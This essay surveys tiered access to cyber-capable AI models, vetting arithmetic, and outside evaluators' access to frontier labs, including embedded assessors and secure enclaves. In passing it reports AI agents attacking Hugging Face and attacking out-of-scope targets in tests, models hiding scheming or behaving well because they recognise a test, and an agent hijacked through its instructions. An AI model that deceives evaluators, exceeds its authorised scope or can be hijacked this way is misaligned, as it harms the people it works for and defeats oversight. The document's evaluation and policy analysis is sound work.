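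Attack data doesn't settle the question either. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 show many more recorded flaws but no yearly growth in the number that attackers exploited. He regards this as evidence of hype, but one would also expect it if the restrictions had worked, or if attackers needed more than three months to change their methods. The figures stop in June, so they cover only the first weeks in which the public could use a Mythos-class model.

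At least one group of outsiders had access to Mythos within days of the launch, though they were apparently more curious than malicious. Five months after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI had a model with its highest cyber rating. But OpenAI hosts its models, so attackers still have to get past its safeguards. An open-weight model of equal ability would remove that obstacle and end the head start.

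## Tiered access: different capabilities for verified users

A developer that opens its model to the public after a limited preview has to decide what the public version will refuse. Tiered access varies the model's capabilities or safeguards by class of user, usually with a cautious version for everyone and a more permissive one for users the developer has verified.

Tiers can differ in the model, the safeguards around it and the terms of use. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for security work and offers it only to approved customers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters. The terms of use cover, for example, which computers a customer may attack, who may use the account and whether the developer keeps a record of requests. Customers who get a more permissive model usually have to accept stricter terms.

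In 2025, OpenAI introduced a simple form of tiered access by requiring organisations to pass an identity check before they could use some models through its API. That year it also began giving vetted customers in the life sciences and biodefence a less restricted version of GPT-5. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need details about a virus that are not available from the public version. The largest programmes are now in cybersecurity, where many people have honest reasons to make requests that look like an attacker's.

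### What a check on the customer can establish

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their customers. Individuals applying to OpenAI's cyber programme show a government document to Persona, an identity-verification company, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic also uses Persona and asks for a live selfie along with the document before unlocking some features, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

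Identity checks can tie an account to a real person, and a company's application can show that the person works there. If someone uses the account to attack a hospital, the developer can give investigators a name, which should deter people with a career or a business to lose. The checks also make it harder for someone whose account has been closed to open a new one.

Identity checks can't establish what a person intends. A criminal can have a genuine passport, and an honest tester can turn dishonest after approval. A passport also doesn't show that the code belongs to the customer or that a client has agreed to a test, so OpenAI relies on legal attestations from customers and monitors what they do. It tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

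### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Once individuals had verified their identity through an automated process, the company's safeguards interrupted their security work less often. A few invited organisations could use more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibited all users from stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

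In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic, by contrast, had chosen the partners itself for Project Glasswing, which it announced a week earlier.

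Many defenders still met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that responders couldn't use frontier models to help them after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face that summer. Goller thinks OpenAI's new tiers close this gap in access.

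OpenAI introduced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. Blue gives verified users fewer refusals on some of the company's general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware, responding to a break-in or checking that a patch works. Red adds the specialised Cyber models and is for writing exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points).

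As of November 2026, an individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass the identity check and register a physical security key. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. An organisation applying for Red describes its security capabilities and the work it wants to do. Signing a contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

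After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or a particular API project, and in newer software the user also has to select it for the request. This should keep the permissive settings out of, say, the company's customer-service chatbot. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for outsiders.

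OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and rates it "Critical". Even organisations that already have Red need separate approval to use this model, and their API requests have to come from a network address on an approved list. OpenAI also doesn't offer fine-tuning of GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to its *Daybreak Red*, so customers can't use OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train away the remaining safeguards.

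Monitoring is difficult when customers have zero data retention, because OpenAI doesn't keep their requests and so has no stored logs to search for misuse. Security firms have good reason to want this arrangement, since their requests may describe flaws that their clients haven't fixed. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit these customers' use of its most permissive models. By November they could use GPT-6 Cyber if they set up Private Safety Processing, which is meant to check for misuse without ordinary data retention.

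### How much each tier unlocks

In August OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced cyber requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login or gaining an administrator's powers. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. OpenAI wrote the test itself, and the results, published in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), measure willingness to help more than the quality of the help.

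Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, so the half-point difference means the filters accounted for very few of the refusals in this test, and the model itself had learned to refuse. OpenAI had to train a different model to change that. Anyone who steals a Blue account gets almost none of this kind of help from Sol.

Blue can still be useful to defenders, because the test consists of requests that Blue isn't meant to unlock. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives a better idea of the middle tier. Ordinary GPT-5.5 wouldn't write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a set of tools for building websites. The version for verified users wrote the exploit, which would help someone check that a patch worked. When asked to run it on a live website, that version declined and suggested defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built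 a tool for the job and tried it on a vulnerable test server.

The first Cyber models differed from OpenAI's ordinary models mostly in being more permissive, and had little extra skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-6 Cyber, however, beat GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, including ones that Astra attempted without refusing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). An intruder who gets into the top tier therefore now gains a more capable model as well as a more permissive one.

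In November, Blue still reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several earlier models, but OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6 Astra and the 6.1 and 6.2 models, kept their standard safeguards for Blue users. In one test, models had to write exploits for known flaws in applications such as GitLab. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra under Blue refused them all, according to *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* on the Belarusian technology site kv.by. OpenAI is working to extend the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until then, verified individuals who want fewer refusals have to use an older model.

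### What people have found with these models

Max Justicz, a robotics start-up's chief technology officer whose hobby is security, used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw that could let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He told Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, that he gave the model code in which he had once found a bug and asked for others at least as bad. It returned an answer in two hours. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, issued a patch. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits. That is a lot for a hobby, but a company or criminal gang could easily afford it.

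OpenAI's own researchers produced most of the larger numbers. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, they found two flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome, and an attacker could combine the two. With GPT-6 Cyber, they found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, although earlier AI models had already searched the browser. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, confirmed that the model had found serious flaws and helped fix them.

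They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown and that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced only 166 exploits under comparable conditions. Linus Torvalds had found the volume of security reports almost unmanageable in May, but was more hopeful on 8 November. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes him as saying that fixes were now arriving faster than reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

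OpenAI's staff don't have to apply to Daybreak, so their results are evidence of what the models can do, but little evidence of the value of opening them to vetted outsiders. Justicz's discovery is better evidence of that value, and so is the experience of SpecterOps, a security company. Its technology chief said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish some work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. But OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and a few successes don't show how much the average member gains.

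### One model under two names

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on Fable and the company's other public models block most cyber work and, the company admits, sometimes interrupt secure coding. The security practitioner Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described how an earlier set of Claude's safeguards stopped honest work in April.

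The verification programme that admitted the Glasswing partners in October has three tiers. All include Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 but differ in how much the filters block. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 5.5 attempted ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each, under the safeguards for each level of access. The table shows the results alongside OpenAI's. The two companies' tests differ, so results can be compared only within each company.

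| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Result in the company's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | No application | Secure coding and code review | 1.5% of advanced requests completed |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | 95.0%, with GPT-5.6-Cyber |
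| Anthropic, standard | No application | Code review, patching, finding flaws in one's own code | None of 50 attempts succeeded |
| Defense Access | Organisations and some individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware and flaws | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized Access | A small group of organisations | Testing high-risk systems such as power grids | 67.6% with no safeguards |

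The filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt for users without special access and none for Red Team users. Anthropic can therefore serve several classes of customer with one model by changing the filters for each. But the public model has the same underlying abilities, so anyone who got past its filters would get about as much help as a Red Team customer. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals stayed in place when OpenAI removed its filters.

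Under Defense Access, four of 50 attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 57% of the time. The real chance may be lower, because all four successes could have come from one easy challenge. Anthropic would also have a series of blocked attempts to investigate.

Anthropic also considers things that an identity document can't show. Its *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the organisation's access or compel it to share that access. The company is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. These are sensible questions, but answering them takes far more judgement than checking a passport, and a refused applicant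 would find the answers harder to dispute.

### The arithmetic of vetting

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tier and 20 of them are malicious. The reviewers approve 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. They admit 8,982 honest applicants and one malicious one, and they refuse 998 honest applicants and 19 malicious ones. About 98% of the people they refuse are honest, even though they keep out 95% of the malicious applicants.

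A more lenient review might pass 99% of honest applicants and 30% of malicious ones. It would admit 9,880 defenders and six attackers. That is 898 more defenders and five more attackers than before, or about 180 extra defenders for each extra attacker. The lenient review is better if those 180 defenders prevent more harm than the extra attacker causes. That is plausible for a tier that helps people analyse malware but much less plausible for one that helps them attack power grids, so it makes sense to vet more strictly at higher tiers.

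The calculation assumes that each attacker applies once. If each could apply ten times under new identities, with the same 5% chance each time, about eight of the 20 would get in. This supports the rule OpenAI had in August, which barred people who failed Daybreak verification from trying again or appealing. But nearly all the people that rule shuts out are honest. Letting refused applicants submit better evidence under the same identity would help honest applicants without giving attackers ten new chances.

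Fernholz reports that security professionals complain that they can't use the best technology while criminals can run open-weight models with the refusals removed. If one of those models is as capable as the restricted one, premise (4) fails, and the 998 honest people lose access to a useful tool while the 19 refused attackers download another.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Once a programme has thousands of members, their accounts become targets for theft. If thieves took over 0.1% of the 8,983 accounts in the example each year, they would gain about nine accounts a year, compared with the one attacker who got through vetting. Checking identity when members join does not prevent these thefts.

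OpenAI therefore makes individual members of Daybreak sign in with a physical key. In a typical phishing attack, someone enters a password on a fake website and the thief uses it on the real one. A hardware key signs a one-time challenge that is valid only for the real site, so the thief has nothing to reuse. The key doesn't help if malware takes over the computer after the owner signs in, and it doesn't protect API keys, the strings of characters that programs use in place of a password. The list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber makes a stolen API key much less useful. Anthropic has gone further and told Defense Access customers to stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

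A dishonest employee of an approved firm is harder to stop, because she has the right employer, security key and office network. She could use the model to attack a company that has never hired her firm. Administrators can limit how many colleagues have the same access, and OpenAI monitors for activity outside a customer's authorisation. But OpenAI may not know which of the firm's clients have agreed to a test. It could ask customers to register their targets in advance, then check their activity against that list. OpenAI recommends that customers specify which systems are in scope, but mainly to control the AI agent.

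Controlling the agent is a separate problem, since a model can attack the wrong system even when its user is honest. OpenAI tests for this by placing a tempting but forbidden target near the permitted one. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the forbidden target in 0.07% of tests, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it in its own test environment. Goller argues that customers still need to watch what these agents can reach on their networks and to contain the damage if one goes wrong.

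### Partners who pass the capability on

Ordinary members of Daybreak can't embed its models in products. OpenAI's separate partner programme lets IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and others use the Cyber models in their products and client projects, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber and Expands Its Daybreak Security Program* (2026). This can help a hospital that has no security team. But the partner then decides who benefits, and a careless partner could undo OpenAI's vetting.

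Anthropic treats managed services and products differently because they differ in who controls the model. In a managed service, the approved firm's staff run the model and give the client a finished report or a repaired program. The client never writes a prompt or sees the raw output, so the people Anthropic vetted remain in control. A member firm can apply for permission to offer such a service. With a product, such as a scanner that customers run themselves, people Anthropic has never checked can direct the model at least a little. Anthropic isn't yet taking applications for products, though in August it was already working with selected partners to build Mythos 5 into theirs, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

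Some coding tools have each user link the tool to an Anthropic account and apply for access individually. This lets users keep a familiar product while Anthropic still knows who they are. Anthropic does not grant Specialized Access this way.

### Applicants without an institution

Independent researchers cannot get into either company's tiers for offensive work through its ordinary application process. This excludes some of the people who find serious flaws in their spare time. The rule may still be right for the most dangerous models, since a company has an address, staff who might notice misuse and a business to lose. But a malicious applicant can set up a company in order to apply, which an honest volunteer may have no reason to do.

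The lower tiers are more open. OpenAI's Blue doesn't require an employer, but the paid plan and the hardware key cost money, and people without an acceptable identity document can't complete the check. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Such a record is better evidence of good faith than a passport, though newcomers can't have one yet.

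Verification errors are also harder on individuals, who have no account manager to call. In August, OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its verification and removed the affected Blue users' access. OpenAI apologised and let them reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

Justicz got into Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He complained that OpenAI had recently made Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities. A company that knows little more about its members than their names has good reason to limit what they can do, but stricter checks might have kept him out before he found the flaw in Ubuntu. In November OpenAI still said only that Blue had "thousands" of members, the same word it had used in April for its planned expansion.

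## Access for outside researchers and evaluators

A penetration tester using Daybreak Red can get answers that the public can't, but she sees only the model's answers. Researchers studying the model itself may need to look inside it, retrain it or read its developer's records. A developer that allows this may expose its trade secrets, and the researchers may publish findings it dislikes.

### What a study needs to see

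A researcher with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect or alter its internals. Several other kinds of access fall between or alongside these two, and some research questions can be answered only with a particular kind.

| Access | What the researcher gets | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model's answers to her prompts | How often does the public version give dangerous medical advice in Swahili? |
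| Output probabilities | The chance the model gave each possible next token | How likely is a harmful reply that is too rare to turn up in ordinary testing? |
| Hidden reasoning | The full working that the model writes before its answer | Did the model write that it was probably in a test before it behaved well? |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on her own examples | How many examples does it take to undo the refusals? |
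| Activations and gradients | The numbers inside the network as it runs, and how small changes to them would affect the output | Does the network register that a statement is false when its reasoning and answer both treat it as true? |
| Earlier checkpoints | Copies that the developer saved during training | When in training did the model start to cheat on its tasks? |
| A version without refusals | The same model without the training that makes it decline | How well can it plan an attack that the public version won't discuss? |
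| Training data and documentation | The text the model learned from, and the company's records | Had the model already seen the questions in a test that it passed? |

Researchers who can see a model's output probabilities, and not just its replies, can estimate the chance of a rare reply with far fewer attempts. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chance of a whole reply is the product of the chances of its tokens, each given the ones before. If a harmful reply has five tokens and each has a 10% chance, the model will produce that reply on average once in 100,000 attempts. A researcher who can see the probabilities can work this out by running the reply through the model once. With sampling alone, she would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The calculation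 covers only that exact wording, so she would have to repeat it for other phrasings.

Evaluators most need access to a model's hidden reasoning when the model might behave well only because it suspects a test. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Extra training cut the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned that models may have improved partly because they had become better at recognising tests, and that its results relied on being able to read and trust their reasoning. A tester who saw only the answers would have measured the improvement but had little way to check whether test recognition partly explained it. However, hidden reasoning is also what companies most want to keep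 from rivals who might distil their models.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, so it partly substitutes for a version of the model without them. But the training may damage the model's skills, in which case the tester would underestimate what the model can do.

### The case for going beyond black-box tests

In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied how much access outside researchers need. They classified the kinds of access, analysed which kinds earlier research had used most, and interviewed AI researchers about which mattered most to their work. They found that a lack of access to the relevant models often limited research, and that researchers in different fields needed very different kinds of access. They recommended a "research API" and said developers should give each researcher only as much access as the work required,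 to keep the risk of the model spreading low.

The interviews were an important part of this design because counting published papers misses the studies that researchers couldn't attempt with the access they had.

Three months later, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts will miss too much, since a clean result may mean only that they tried the wrong prompts. With gradients, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a bad answer, which makes the search for failures far more efficient. With activations, they can sometimes tell whether a fix removed the cause of a failure or only hid the failure. Casper and his co-authors also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.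 To prevent leaks, they suggested that auditors work through special interfaces or on site, under legal duties like those of auditors in other industries.

White-box methods are still immature, and a researcher can misread a model's activations as easily as its answers. These flaws weaken any claim that white-box access makes an audit reliable. They don't make black-box tests any better, though, and auditors with white-box access can still run those tests.

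By 2026 people were proposing standard levels of auditing. One scheme for leading AI developers has four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Its premise is that publishing more information can't settle whether a system is trustworthy, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

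### White-box research at a distance

Researchers can study a model's internals without holding the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a Northeastern University project funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets them do this with large open-weight models that few universities could run themselves.

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores the location of a famous building. She uses NDIF's software library, NNsight, to write a short program that runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copies the activations at one layer from the second sentence into the first, and records whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. NNsight sends these instructions to a server that already has the model loaded, and the server returns the results she asked for. She can repeat the experiment at other layers to find where the information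 matters. Many researchers can share one copy of the model this way.

NDIF is strong evidence that remote white-box research is technically possible. But its models are already public, so it has no weights to protect. A company with private weights would have to stop researchers from writing a program that sends them the weights. It could cap how much data leaves the server. At 100 megabytes a day, someone would need 600 days to extract a 60-gigabyte file, about the size of Meta's Glimmer. The cap would also hinder legitimate research, since the activations from a large set of documents can run to many gigabytes. The company could instead run the experiments inside a secure enclave.

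### Credits, legal protection and early testing

Most researchers studying closed models get much less access than NDIF offers. OpenAI's researcher programme has offered up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic has given credits for safety research. These credits generally pay for sampling. At 500 tokens each, the 300,000 attempts in the earlier example would use 150 million tokens and cost $1,500 at $10 per million.

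Researchers who test a model's refusals behave much like abusers, so the host may close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to protect people who test models in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. A company offering a legal safe harbour would promise not to sue them for this work, and one offering a technical safe harbour would promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Because an abuser could claim to be a researcher, the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet people in advance. This would also stop companies from favouring researchers they expect to be friendly.

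Developers often let selected outside testers use a model before its release. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training over several months, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3. It said it had worked with organizations including the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. OpenAI has supported such early evaluations since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to fix problems, but the developer may keep changing the model, so the results may not apply to the released version.

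Government institutes get this access under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system worked before they attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. A quick outside test might have ended with the conclusion that the flaws were useless.

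In the summer of 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, contains some of the most specific terms for evaluators. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose large-scale risks, signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they agree to give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, including its reasoning, and generally to a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to sue evaluators who follow rules of good conduct. The code leaves signatories room to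 decide how much access is "adequate" and which evaluators qualify.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers usually see the model and the documents a company chooses to send. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this lets evaluators watch a model develop during training, talk to staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

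In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". The investigation of the attack had shown the limits of short visits. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

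On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo and METR already tested models for several companies. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The table draws on Transluce's announcement and on the terms quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

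| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Length and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour, some staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
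| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Problems that show up in a model's internals during training | The internals of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

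Together, these assessors will have most of the kinds of access that Casper and his co-authors wanted in 2024. The tightest limits are on conversations with employees. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, says that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

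Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor can request any document she knows about, but she may need a casual remark or an old message to learn that a document exists.

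Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him. He called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Two other safety researchers whom OpenAI fired made similar objections. All three have a grievance against the company, and another critic, Mother Jones, has a parent organisation that has sued OpenAI. But Transluce, one of the chosen assessors, agrees with them on the main point. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the laboratory's access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

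Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked good partners and useful investigations, but notes that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. He adds that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three researchers for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, remaining employees may hesitate to volunteer information to an assessor.

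In reply, OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

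This is a fair defence of a cautious first phase, and companies do have secrets to protect, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more two months earlier. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which will be an early test of whether the access gets deeper.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement a month before OpenAI did. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* adds that Anthropic's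 leaders encouraged staff to work directly with the METR employees. As described, this access is much closer to an employee's than anything OpenAI has offered so far.

METR has the best terms Anthropic gives anyone. The company is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. METR is in the third tier, which has employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the second. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is still in the first tier.

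Two reports that METR published on 5 November indicate what such access can produce. They came from an earlier project, separate from the embedded programme, but METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

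Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that its evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster.

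The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is better evidence of independence because METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had shared a private version of its August risk report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have found it much harder to challenge Anthropic on that point.

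### Independence and secrecy

Outside scrutiny is one of the benefits of openness in premise (5) and a way to hold a developer to account under premise (6). Published weights allow some of this scrutiny because anyone can study them without asking, whereas the developer of a closed model usually chooses its own examiners.

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their evaluators. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because a visitor who learns how OpenAI trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. But a company can also pass over people it expects to be difficult, and outsiders will rarely find out.

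Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees, and Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot. But Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company that also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Even unpaid evaluators need the companies' cooperation. METR relies on access and tokens that AI companies have given it, and would have much less to report without them.

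The right to publish can matter more than the depth of access. An evaluator who sees everything but needs the company's permission to publish can advise the company but can't independently inform the public. Redaction is less restrictive if the evaluator can say what effect it had. OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce's report, but Transluce can disclose whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will give the full version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

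Companies may also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that the company broke its own rules, because the public has more reason to know that quickly.

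A company can respond to an unwelcome report by not inviting the evaluators back. OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo and Transluce last for months or weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal would do at least some harm to OpenAI's reputation. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's leaders compare embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Those examiners usually work for a public regulator, and the bank cannot choose or remove them.

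## Secure enclaves: using or testing weights that nobody outside can copy

Anthropic relies on METR's staff to keep quiet about most of what they see in its offices. A secure enclave replaces some of that trust in people with trust in hardware. The enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer where software can work on data that the machine's operator can't read. This approach is called confidential computing.

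### A test with two secrets

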